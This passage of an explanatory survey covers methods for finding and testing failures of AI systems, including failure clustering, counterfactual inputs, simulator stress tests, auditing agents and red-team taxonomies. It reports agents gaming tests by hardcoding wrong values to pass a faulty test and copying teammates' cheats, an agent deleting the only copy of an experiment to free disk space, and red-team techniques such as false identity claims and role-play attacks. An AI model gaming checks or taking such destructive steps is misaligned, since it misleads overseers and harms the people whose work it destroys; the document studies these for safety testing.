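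A developer's own logs are a better source because they include successes. The developer can protect privacy by having a language model summarise each conversation without personal details, and by showing analysts only groups above a minimum size, but the minimum size also hides rare failures. Logs don't usually show which conversations went wrong, so the developer has to detect failures before grouping them.

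Checking whether an agent completed its task is the obvious way to find failures, but it can miss serious harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then finished its task and the benchmark scored the run as solved, so a team that collected only failed runs would miss it.

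### From transcripts to named groups

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, an early system for finding patterns in failures. It looked for weaknesses in CLIP, which many image generators used to interpret text. MultiMon searched for pairs of sentences that differ in meaning but have nearly the same CLIP embedding, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". A generator that relies on CLIP is likely to draw at least one sentence in each pair wrongly. A language model then described the general patterns behind 150 such pairs and wrote new pairs to fit each pattern.

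With GPT-4 as the language model, MultiMon found 14 patterns, including a tendency to ignore negation. Tong and colleagues tested 100 of the new sentence pairs on image generators, and 80% produced at least one wrong image, compared with 20% for a baseline that started from random sentence pairs. When they asked language models to guess CLIP's weaknesses without any examples, the models named only two of the 14 patterns, which suggests that most of the information came from the collected failures.

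Developers now use a similar process for transcripts of language models and agents:

1. They collect transcripts of failures.
2. A language model reads each transcript and writes a short account of what went wrong.
3. Software computes an embedding of each account and groups similar ones.
4. A person or a language model names each group.
5. People check a sample of the results.

*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a given text, illustrates the third and fourth steps. A language model wrote about 30,000 descriptions of faulty reasoning steps, and software sorted 86% of them into 138 clusters. Each cluster needed at least 50 members, so rarer problems could not form their own. The software also tended to separate descriptions by subject, so six of the 20 largest clusters contained the same kind of mistake, mixing up entities or their properties, in different fields. The researchers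 merged these six into one category, which avoided listing the same weakness six times.

ErrorMap replaces the embeddings with a language model that sorts short error labels into categories, one batch at a time. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, applied it to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each failure, the language model received the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models, and identified the first major error. The resulting taxonomy has 17 categories. The largest, with 16% of the failures, was leaving out something the task required.

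These categories are failure modes rather than triggering conditions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose this approach because a question's topic doesn't reveal why a model got it wrong. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were often slips such as miscalculations. Knowing this helps a developer decide what to improve. To find a triggering condition, someone still has to read the failures in a category such as "missing required element" and look for a property the requests share, such as several instructions in one sentence.

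### Disagreement about causes

The account written in the second step is a judgement about the cause. Nobody has measured what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and experts who read the same transcript often blame different steps in it.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 289 transcripts of agents working together. Three experts, who had passed an interview and a trial task, independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another might accept their decision to start by writing code.

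Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In Rahman and colleagues' study, two people reached a kappa of 0.73 on which step of a run was the first mistake. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given the information the agent had at the time, and led away from any path to a solution. The other study gave its experts no such guidance, in order to capture different points of view. A precise definition therefore probably improves agreement, although the tasks and systems also differed.

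Agreement on the type of mistake depends on how detailed the categories are. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify mistakes that people had marked. The models reached a kappa of 0.66 when choosing among ten broad families, but only 0.30 for detailed categories, the kind a tester would need. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four human experts also struggled to agree, reaching a kappa of 0.40 when judging whether agents had properly grounded what they told each other.

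*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of research agents, reports a much higher kappa of 0.85. Three experts reached it in the fifth round, after repeatedly adding, merging and clarifying categories. They agreed more easily on visible contradictions, such as code that didn't match the report, than on failures of the agent's judgement. A high kappa shows that people have learned to apply the categories in the same way, but they could all still be wrong about the cause.

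The most common type of mistake may be the result of an earlier one, even when everyone agrees on the mistakes. Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes and found that invalid actions were the most frequent, but these mostly followed from an earlier error. The errors that started a failure were more often in reasoning or planning. A step was about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step had been wrong, so one early error could add many entries to a cluster. Counting each run once and examining the situation just before its first mistake is therefore a better way to find a triggering condition.

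Language models are not yet reliable at finding the first mistake in a run. The best of the six large models that Rahman and colleagues tested located it in 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that they trained for this task did better. In the study of the three experts, general-purpose models did better when the researchers sampled several answers and accepted any cause that an expert had named. Sampling several answers is useful for generating hypotheses, but a pipeline that records a single cause for each failure would still record many doubtful causes.

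### Do two runs or two teams find the same groups?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the stability of their taxonomy by building it again with different settings. They compared the categories by hand.

| Second run | Original categories found again | New categories that matched an original one |
|---|---|---|
| Larger sample of failures, reworded prompt | 88% | 88% |
| Smaller sample, smaller language model | 52% | 100% |

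The categories that differed in the first comparison were mostly rare. The differences therefore matter less to someone who wants an overview of common errors than to someone looking for rare conditions.

The labels for individual failures were less stable than the broad categories. When the researchers reworded the prompt and examined 100 pairs of labels, the two labels described different errors in 25% of the pairs. In the rest, the labels were compatible, though often one was more specific than the other.

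The ErrorMap paper also reports that the categories were 92% accurate, but the test was easy. A second language model had to choose between the category ErrorMap had assigned and another picked at random. It could often have chosen ErrorMap's category even if a third had fitted the failure better.

MultiMon's results depended on both the language model and the data. GPT-4 found 14 patterns, Claude found 11 and GPT-3.5 found eight. Each of the two collections of sentences revealed a type of confusion that the other did not, one about time and the other about numbers. A team that ran the system only once would not have known that it had missed any patterns.

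Results can differ even more between separate teams. The best-known taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Researchers derived it from more than 1,600 transcripts from seven agent frameworks (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*). It groups 14 failure modes into problems with system design, communication and checking the result.

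*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares MAST with a newer taxonomy of 65 failure types, based on published research and problems recorded on GitHub. Every MAST failure mode corresponds to at least one of the 65 types, but 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. Part of the gap exists because developers on GitHub also report problems with building and maintaining their systems. MAST, however, makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

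Even the size of the gap depends on judgement. When the researchers inspected 50 GitHub failures one by one, they concluded that MAST could not express 78% of them. Their mapping between the two taxonomies gave 66% for the same failures, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. *AgentRx* (2026), which diagnoses individual failed runs, has several labels that MAST lacks, including one for invalid tool calls and one for system failures. A failure that fits no category in one taxonomy may have a category in another.

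### Turning a cluster into a testable condition

Comparing failed runs with successful ones can show that a suspected cause of failure is also common in successes. Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 transcripts of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. Repeating a step is one of MAST's failure modes, but it appeared in more than 90% of the successful runs by the model Kimi-K2, so looking only at failed runs could have made it seem like a major cause of failure. An engineer checking whether a service has recovered also has to look at the same measurement more than once.

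The comparison was less clear for "incorrect verification", in which an agent declares success without checking properly. For Gemini-3-Flash, Sebin and colleagues report a 52% increase in this failure mode in failed runs compared with successful ones. They call it fatal in one part of their analysis and recoverable in another. The reasoning may also be circular, because anyone who knows that a run failed has a reason to describe its checks as inadequate.

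Successes also need to be comparable with the failures. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were on average 13% to 83% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs in which 19 agents had attempted the same 500 tasks. When they compared successes and failures on the same task, the failed runs tended to be shorter. Difficult tasks had led to both long runs and failures, so the longer average for failed runs doesn't show that long runs make agents fail. Comparing runs on the same task also has a weakness, because the successes and failures come from different agents, and better agents may simply work more thoroughly.

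Mehtiyev and Assunção also looked for properties of the tasks themselves, which are closer to triggering conditions. They compared 12 tasks that no agent had solved with 25 that every agent had solved. All 37 needed only a small change to one file. Of 90 properties, five differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance. The clearest difference was in the number of failing tests that the change had to fix, which averaged 2.4 for the unsolved tasks and 1.2 for the solved ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the differences in testing requirements were no longer significant among the very smallest changes. The researchers then read the transcripts and attributed the failures to gaps in the agents' knowledge and their understanding of how the software fitted together, which is plausible but is again a judgement based on failures.

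The refund agent's developers could test their smallest cluster with a case-control study, a method from epidemiology. They would first restate the cluster as a condition recognisable from the request alone, such as "the customer is returning a gift that someone else paid for". They would then collect a new set of failures and a random sample of successes from the same period. The failures need to be new because the developers used the old ones to come up with the condition. A person or a language model would then check each request for the condition without seeing the agent's response or the outcome.

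| | Gift return | Other request |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 170 |
| Sampled successes | 10 | 990 |

The odds of a gift return are 30/170 among the failures and 10/990 among the successes, so the odds ratio is about 17. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is close to the lift, so the developers can estimate the lift without labelling all 100,000 requests. The estimate is rough because the sample of successes contains only ten gift returns, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (about 8 to 36) is far above 1.

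If gift returns are most common in January, when the shop is also busiest, the developers can match each failure with successes from the same week. This removes the effect of the season. Matching can't remove differences that nobody thought to match on, so the developers still need to change the requests to find out whether gifts cause the errors.

Successes seem to matter more for testing a condition than for thinking of one. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o questions that various language models had answered wrongly and asked it to describe the pattern. The questions' labels already showed which school skills or subjects each model was weak in. In six of seven settings, GPT-4o's descriptions matched these known weaknesses better when it saw only failures than when a different method had it contrast failures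 with successes. However, the score did not penalise wrong descriptions, which successes are most useful for ruling out.

In the same study, Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-4o had one such skill, which accounted for 11% of its errors. GPT-3.5 had five, which together accounted for 38%. A list of only these high-risk skills would have left out most of both models' errors, which were on skills where the models usually succeeded. Dividing the problems another way might have isolated more of the errors.

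## Changing inputs to find what causes a failure

A case-control study could link the refund agent's wrong payments to gift returns, but these requests might also be longer than others or more often lack an order number. To find out whether the gift itself matters, the developers can take one request, change only who paid for the item, and run the agent on both versions. If the agent pays correctly on one version and wrongly on the other, the changed request is a counterfactual input, which is a plausible, minimally changed version of an input that makes the model behave differently.

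### The smallest change that matters

Counterfactual input search looks for such changes systematically. In its general form, the task is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to H(x′) ≠ H(x) and x′ ∈ R

where x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, and d measures how far apart they are. H is 1 if the system behaves hazardously and 0 if it does not, and R is the set of realistic inputs. A tester can start from a safe input and look for a change that makes the behaviour hazardous, or start from a failure and look for a change that removes it. If the model's output is partly random, H becomes a rate over repeated runs, and the tester has to decide how large a change in that rate counts.

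The terms mean different things for different kinds of input.

| Input | Distance | Hazardous behaviour | What keeps the change realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Number of properties changed, or difference between embeddings | A detector misses a pedestrian who is still there | An image generator trained on real photographs, plus checks on the result |
| Driving scenario | Changes in speeds, gaps and starting positions | The car hits something or comes too close | Physical limits and rules for how other road users move |
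| Text | Number of words or facts changed | The agent pays the wrong amount | A person or a language model judges whether a user could have written it |

Total pixel change is an obvious but poor measure of the distance between images. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it favours edits that spread many tiny changes over the whole picture, which are uninformative to the user. Turning a pedestrian's grey jacket yellow, by contrast, changes thousands of pixels but only one property, which a tester can write down.

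Counterfactual inputs must be realistic. Adversarial examples, such as the altered image of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon, don't have to be. Methods for computing them keep the change to the input small but don't check whether the result could occur in use. The same paper warns that a pattern which fools every classifier trained on the same data can pass several standard tests for counterfactuals, because those tests check only whether the edit changes the decision and also works on other classifiers. The pattern fails a test of whether a second model can learn anything from the edits.

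The behaviour also has to be wrong, and a changed prediction may be correct. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to an image that would flip a model's prediction. For a smile detector, that might be a change to the curve of the mouth, and the new prediction would then be correct. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) looks for changes that should not affect the prediction, such as a different hair colour. Defining H as hazardous behaviour also rules out correct changes of prediction, because they harm nobody.

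A single counterfactual shows that a change mattered for one input. To estimate the failure rate under an imposed condition, testers have to make the same change to many inputs. Suppose they turn the pedestrian's jacket yellow in 1,000 images, and the detector misses 40 people only after the edit and 10 only before it. Yellow clothing sometimes helps the detector, but overall it raises the miss rate by three percentage points.

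### Testing with generated images

Image generators made this kind of test practical for vision models. In an early version, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, tested a classifier as follows:

1. A generator draws many images of one object, such as a fly, and the classifier labels them.
2. A captioning model describes the images that the classifier got wrong.
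3. The generator draws new images from each description.
4. If the classifier fails more often on these than on ordinary flies, the researchers shorten the description to find the part responsible.

Wiles and colleagues counted only serious confusions, and found three such descriptions for three objects they had picked at random.

| Object and added description | All failures | One specific error |
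|---|---|---|
| Fly, "on a flower" | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "in a net" | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chain-link fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |

The researchers then searched the web for 30 real photographs of each kind. The number of flies mistaken for bees rose from zero to two when the fly was on a flower, and the number of crayfish mistaken for fences rose from zero to four when the crayfish was in a net. Both changes are in the expected direction, but with samples this small, either could be due to chance. The failure rates on generated images clearly don't carry over to real ones, perhaps because generators produce unusually typical examples. On ordinary test photographs, the classifier failed on 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish.

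This method generates a new picture each time, so adding "on a flower" may also produce a closer view or brighter colours. Prabhu and colleagues' method, LANCE, edits existing photographs instead. A captioning model describes the photograph, a language model changes one element of the description, and an image generator alters the photograph to match. The element can be the main subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style. In one case, a classifier that recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies failed when LANCE changed the huskies to schnauzers.

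LANCE's edits lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by 4 to 8 percentage points, and background changes had the largest effect. But people who examined 50 of the edited images judged that about 5% no longer matched their original label. For example, replacing a typewriter with a stapler removes the space bar that the classifier is supposed to find. Such errors could account for a good part of the measured drop.

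Newer work extends the approach to other tasks and gives the tester more control. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that assign every pixel to an object or surface, as a car must do to tell the road from the pavement. They changed the colour, material, size or position of one object, or the weather or style of the whole image. Large models that can label objects outside a fixed list were no more robust to changes in size and position than older models.

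### What else the edit changed

An edit supports a causal claim only if nothing else changed that could affect the model, but image editors often make unintended changes. In LANCE, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. Yin and colleagues call this "edits leakage" and found that even recolouring an object could disturb its surroundings. They address it with a mask, which outlines the area that the editor may alter. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a mask to check the finished image. An edit passes if it changed enough inside the outline and very little outside it.

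A realistic generator can also make the cause of a failure harder to find. Oueslati and colleagues designed theirs to preserve the correlations between features. If umbrellas nearly always appear with rain in the training photographs, such a generator may add wet streets along with the umbrella. The picture will look natural, but the tester again can't tell whether the umbrella or the rain caused the failure. To find out, the tester has to accept some unusual-looking pictures, such as an umbrella in sunshine.

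Masks cannot detect faint traces that the editing software leaves in an image. Testers can measure the effect of these traces by instructing the software to reproduce an image without changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with 500 images and a model that answers questions about pictures, and compared the effect with that of removing one object.

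| How the model answered | Answers that changed after no intended edit | Answers that changed after removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explanation | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Reasoning first, then answer | 8.0% | 13.8% |

The difference is 5.8 percentage points in both cases. A tester who skipped the control and let the model reason first would have more than doubled the apparent effect of removing an object. Prabhu and colleagues ran a similar control for LANCE and found that accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. That is reassuring, but accuracy can stay the same while some answers become wrong and others become right, so counting changed answers is a stricter check.

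Filtering removes the worst edits but also most of the data. In the same 2026 study, only 36% and 41% of the candidate images from two datasets passed the automatic checks. People who reviewed a sample of the passing images agreed that the right object had been removed in 93% of judgements, and that the question still made sense in 86%. The images that pass may also be those with small objects on plain backgrounds, where removal is easy.

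*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) tested a filter for edited driving images. The researchers turned a simulator's images into scenes such as dust storms and forests, and the filter rejected any in which it detected a change in the shape of the road. People agreed on the validity of 87 image pairs. Of these, the filter had accepted 51, including 3 that were invalid (about 6%), and rejected 36, including 16 that were valid. A failure on an invalid image would be caused by the editing, so someone should check the failing images before an engineer spends time on them.

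### Searching a simulator for failures

A car's actions affect what it meets next, which tests on single images don't capture, so testers search for driving failures in simulators. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the simplest version of this search, falsification, as finding any sequence of disturbances that makes a system violate a stated requirement. The tester defines the requirement, such as "stay at least one metre from other vehicles", and a score for how close each run comes to violating it. An algorithm then adjusts the disturbances, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a violation, and continues until it finds one.

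Falsification may return a failure that would almost never happen, such as one that requires three other drivers to swerve at the same instant. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure:

maximise p(x) subject to the system failing on x

where x is a sequence of disturbances and p(x) is its probability in normal operation. The formula resembles the one for counterfactual inputs, with improbability in place of distance. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains how the search works. A second program, trained by trial and error, chooses a disturbance at each step, such as sensor noise or a gust of wind, and the simulator reports whether the system has failed. An early application looked for the likeliest ways in which a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft could allow a mid-air collision.

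Suppose a car crashes if its radar makes one enormous error, which happens once in a billion steps. It also crashes after three moderate errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100. If the errors are independent, the second sequence has a probability of one in a million, so it is 1,000 times as likely as the first. Adaptive stress testing should return the three moderate errors, while plain falsification could stop at either failure. This result is only as reliable as the assumed probabilities. If moderate radar errors tend to come in bursts, the true probability of three in a row is far higher than one in a million.

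According to *Dynasto* (2026), searches that learn how other cars should behave to cause a crash often keep the initial lanes, gaps and speeds fixed or nearly so, even though varying these can reveal further failures. Dynasto searches over both the initial conditions and the other cars' behaviour.

After a search finds failing scenarios, someone still has to work out which part of each scenario causes the failure. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (October 2026) tries to automate this step as well. It tests a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order in a round room with obstacles. One language model proposes layouts, a second criticises them, and the simulator runs each revised layout 50 times. If the robot does badly, the first model writes a similar layout, and otherwise it writes a different one. The robot completed fewer runs in these layouts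 than in random ones, where it succeeded about 80% of the time.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* then groups the failing layouts by their written descriptions and maps each group to the terms of ISO 21448. One triggering condition is a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, which leaves its planning software stuck. Another is a blocked tile that forces the robot to reverse into an area its lidar does not cover.

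Both explanations are plausible, but the search did not isolate either condition. The language model usually chose the maximum number of obstacles and tiles, so their number alone could explain some of the failures. The evidence for the first condition comes largely from two versions of one layout, and the revised version is described as having fewer obstacles near the start. Over 50 runs, collisions fell from 144 to 89 in the revised version, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs instead of 2. A better test would move the cluster to the far side of the room, keep everything else the same, and run both layouts.

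*Fail2Drive* (2026) builds this kind of comparison into a driving benchmark. It pairs each unfamiliar route with an ordinary one at the same location and with identical traffic, so they differ only by one deliberate change. Simulators suit this better than image editors because they can repeat the rest of the scene exactly.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. According to the review, a simulator can hide real failures if its conditions are easier than those on the road, and its own flaws can cause failures that would never happen in reality. Most of the studies proposed ways to reduce these differences, but making a simulator look more realistic does not establish that a real car would pass or fail the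 same tests.

One remedy is to run each test in several simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe a 70-metre road with three bends where the same lane-keeping software left its lane in two simulators but stayed in it in the third. They counted a failure as valid if it occurred in all three.

| Search method | Failures that were valid |
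|---|---|
| Search in one simulator | 47% |
| Separate searches in two simulators, combined afterwards | 65% |
| One search that runs every test in two simulators | 70% |

More than half of the failures from a single simulator therefore depended on that simulator. Even with the best method, only 70% of failures occurred in all three simulators. Those could still be false alarms if the simulators share a flaw, such as camera images that are too clean. The method also does not find real failures that no simulator reproduces.

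Testers can check for both problems only by comparing simulation with a physical vehicle. Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this using a small vehicle with a real camera and lidar, and found conditions where failures did not carry over. The tests took place indoors, so they provide little evidence about snow or glare on a public road.

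### Prompt pairs and auditing agents

Text is easier to edit than a photograph. The refund agent's developers could write 500 pairs of requests that differ only in who paid. They would also have to change the payer's name in the order record, because otherwise the record would contradict the request, which doesn't happen in real gift returns. As a control, they could reword some requests without changing any fact. If rewording changes the payment in 2% of pairs and making the purchase a gift changes it in 5%, the gift accounts for only about three percentage points.

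Asking the model why it failed cannot replace testing such pairs. In the picture-question study described above, eight models explained their answers. The researchers compared how much removing an object shifted a model's answer with whether its explanation mentioned that object. The average correlation was between 0.13 and 0.30, depending on the dataset and on whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

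Comparing pairs of inputs requires a suspected condition, which developers of general-purpose models often don't have. They can instead use an auditing agent, a language model that looks for situations where another model shows a behaviour described in words. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains models it calls investigator agents to write prompts that trigger a specified behaviour. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri starts from a short description of a situation to explore. Its auditor talks to the tested model over many turns, playing the user and simulating the results of any tools the model calls. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue it differently. Another model then scores the transcript for worrying behaviour.

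An auditing agent produces a set of failing conversations. It may have varied the tone, the task and the tools together, so its transcripts are a source of hypotheses about the cause, like slices and failure clusters. The invented tool results may also look artificial, and a model that detects this might behave differently than in real use. To find a triggering condition, a developer has to take a failing conversation, change one feature at a time, and rerun it.

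### A teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports such experiments on AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value for that input.

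When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each teammate's code. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures come from live teams, in which nobody controlled who saw a cheat. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its teammates more likely to cheat. Vaid therefore planted records, using code from a real cheater in the team experiment, and changed one feature at a time. Most of these comparisons used 84 agents per version, spread over the same 14 problems. Vaid chose the sample sizes, outcome measures and analyses in advance, and did not tell the language models that checked for cheating which version an agent had seen.

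The planted records make it possible to test the parts of the condition separately. The results below are for the main model, gpt-5.6-luna. The "statement" is a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no statement | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Statement only | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cheat, with no label and no statement | 54 of 84 (64%) |
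| Cheat labelled as accepted, no statement | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Cheat with no label, plus the statement | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Cheat labelled as accepted, plus the statement | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Still, acceptance is clearly only part of the condition. A working cheat with no sign of approval was enough to make most agents cheat, and the statement had a large effect even when agents saw no cheat. The table supports both of Vaid's suggestions, that acceptance acts as permission and that the record also supplies a method, since agents could see code that passed where every honest solution had failed.

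Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating only from 96% to 68%, close to the rate for a cheat with no label. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. As a catalogue entry, "a teammate's working cheat is visible" therefore fits the evidence better than "an accepted cheat", which is too narrow. The entry would list acceptance as a factor that makes cheating more likely.

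The effect of a warning depended on where and when it appeared. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. A warning in the record itself made almost no difference. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning in the chat, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Testing warnings and labels separately would have missed the effect of combining them.

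In one experiment, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and a single accepted cheat raised this to 96%. That is a lift of about 2.2 but an odds ratio of about 31, because the two measures diverge when the behaviour is common. For gpt-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%, a lift of nearly 10. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

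Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, in which every agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The condition that triggers cheating therefore also depends on the task, though the experiments did not identify how.

Together, the experiments with planted records show that an agent is more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat, at least for several models on programming tasks that cannot be completed honestly. They do not measure how often this happens in actual use, because every task had a faulty test and, in most experiments, Vaid supplied the first cheat.

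### Reachable failures and frequent failures

The same gap affects every method that creates its own inputs. The number of failures a search finds depends on its algorithm, starting point and computing budget. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) therefore scores the number of failures found separately from how likely those failures are in operation. If half of a search's runs end in failure, those failures may all come from one improbable situation. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that falsification usually converges on a single kind of failure and leaves the others unexplored.

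Image generators distort how often things appear. Wiles and colleagues found a blue crayfish in 9 of 100 generated pictures of crayfish, although only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue. A tester who treated the generated images as a sample of the real world would overestimate the frequency of blue crayfish by a factor of 900.

Developers can avoid the mistake by using controlled pairs to estimate the failure rate when a condition is present, and logs of real use to estimate the condition's exposure, or how often it occurs. Suppose an auditing agent discovers that the refund agent pays the wrong amount half the time when one message asks about forty separate orders. If the logs contain one such message in 200,000 requests, the condition causes one wrong payment in 400,000 requests. Gift returns fail only 3% of the time, but they make up 1% of requests, so they cause 120 times as many wrong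 payments. The developers should fix gift returns first, unless customers learn that they can gain money by asking about forty orders at once and start doing it more often.

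## Red-team taxonomies as catalogues

If customers could profit from the refund agent's mistakes, some of them would look for more. Testers try to find those mistakes first by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They usually organise this work with a taxonomy of harms, techniques or situations. These taxonomies are the closest thing language model developers have to the car engineers' lists, but they focus on the attacker, whom ISO 21448 leaves out.

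### Harms, techniques and situations

Suppose a user tells the refund agent that she is a customer's wife and asks where his parcel is going. The agent gives her the customer's home address. A taxonomy could classify this event in three ways.

| What it classifies | Label | When a tester can apply the label |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Disclosure of personal data | After reading the reply |
| Technique | The user claims a right to the data | Before the agent replies |
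| Situation | The agent can look up any address, and nobody has checked who the user is | Before the agent replies |

The technique and the situation resemble triggering conditions. A tester can create them, count them in the logs, and compare how often the agent discloses an address with and without them. The harm, however, is part of the outcome the tester is trying to explain.

Even a complete list of harms can be useless for finding the inputs that trigger them. The list "loss of privacy, loss of money, any other harm" covers everything the agent could do wrong, but it doesn't show that false identities are a problem.

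Testers sometimes attach harm labels to requests instead of replies. A label such as "asks for advice on violence" describes the input, so it could be a triggering condition. But it is usually a very coarse one, because it covers many requests the model always refuses along with the few it doesn't.

### How the main taxonomies came about

Anthropic produced one of the early taxonomies from its testers' transcripts. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make AI assistants say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts. They embedded each transcript, plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and labelled the visible clusters by hand. They expected some clusters, such as attempts to get offensive remarks, but were surprised by others, such as a small one about animal abuse.

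Reviewers also tagged 1,000 of the transcripts with up to two of 20 topics, most of them kinds of harm. Ganguli and colleagues had drawn up the topics from earlier taxonomies, the content rules of online platforms and the 100 most harmful conversations. Reviewers still often chose "Other", and the researchers concluded that a fixed set of tags was unlikely to be comprehensive. Automatic sorting was also incomplete. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) applied topic-finding software to the larger set of transcripts, and the software produced 38 topics but left 11,365 transcripts (29%) outside all of them.

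A taxonomy built from transcripts can contain only what the testers tried. In Anthropic's crowdworker data, about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts. Nobody asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's own staff had found that a model would misbehave if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of this kind.

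*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) draws on ordinary users instead. Its researchers took two public collections of chatbot conversations and selected the conversations that a moderation tool had flagged. They kept about 16,850 prompts that also drew a harmful answer from a model with light safety training. After reading about 200 of these, they defined 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to find these tactics and new ones in all the prompts. This produced 105,438 instances, which software merged into 5,688 clusters. The number of clusters depends on how similar two definitions had to be for the software to merge them.

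These entries are techniques, so they suit a catalogue of triggering conditions. But the average prompt contained about six tactics, and the list does not show which of them triggered the failure. Like any collection of failures, it also cannot show how often a tactic works.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research literature and consulted experts for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index numbers each type of attack and lists it under the goal it serves. Prompt injection appears under four goals, which shows that knowing the harm is little help in identifying the technique behind it. The report excludes failures that occur without an attacker, such as ordinary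 inaccuracy. Its scope is therefore nearly the opposite of ISO 21448's, and a developer who used only one of the two documents would miss much of what the other covers.

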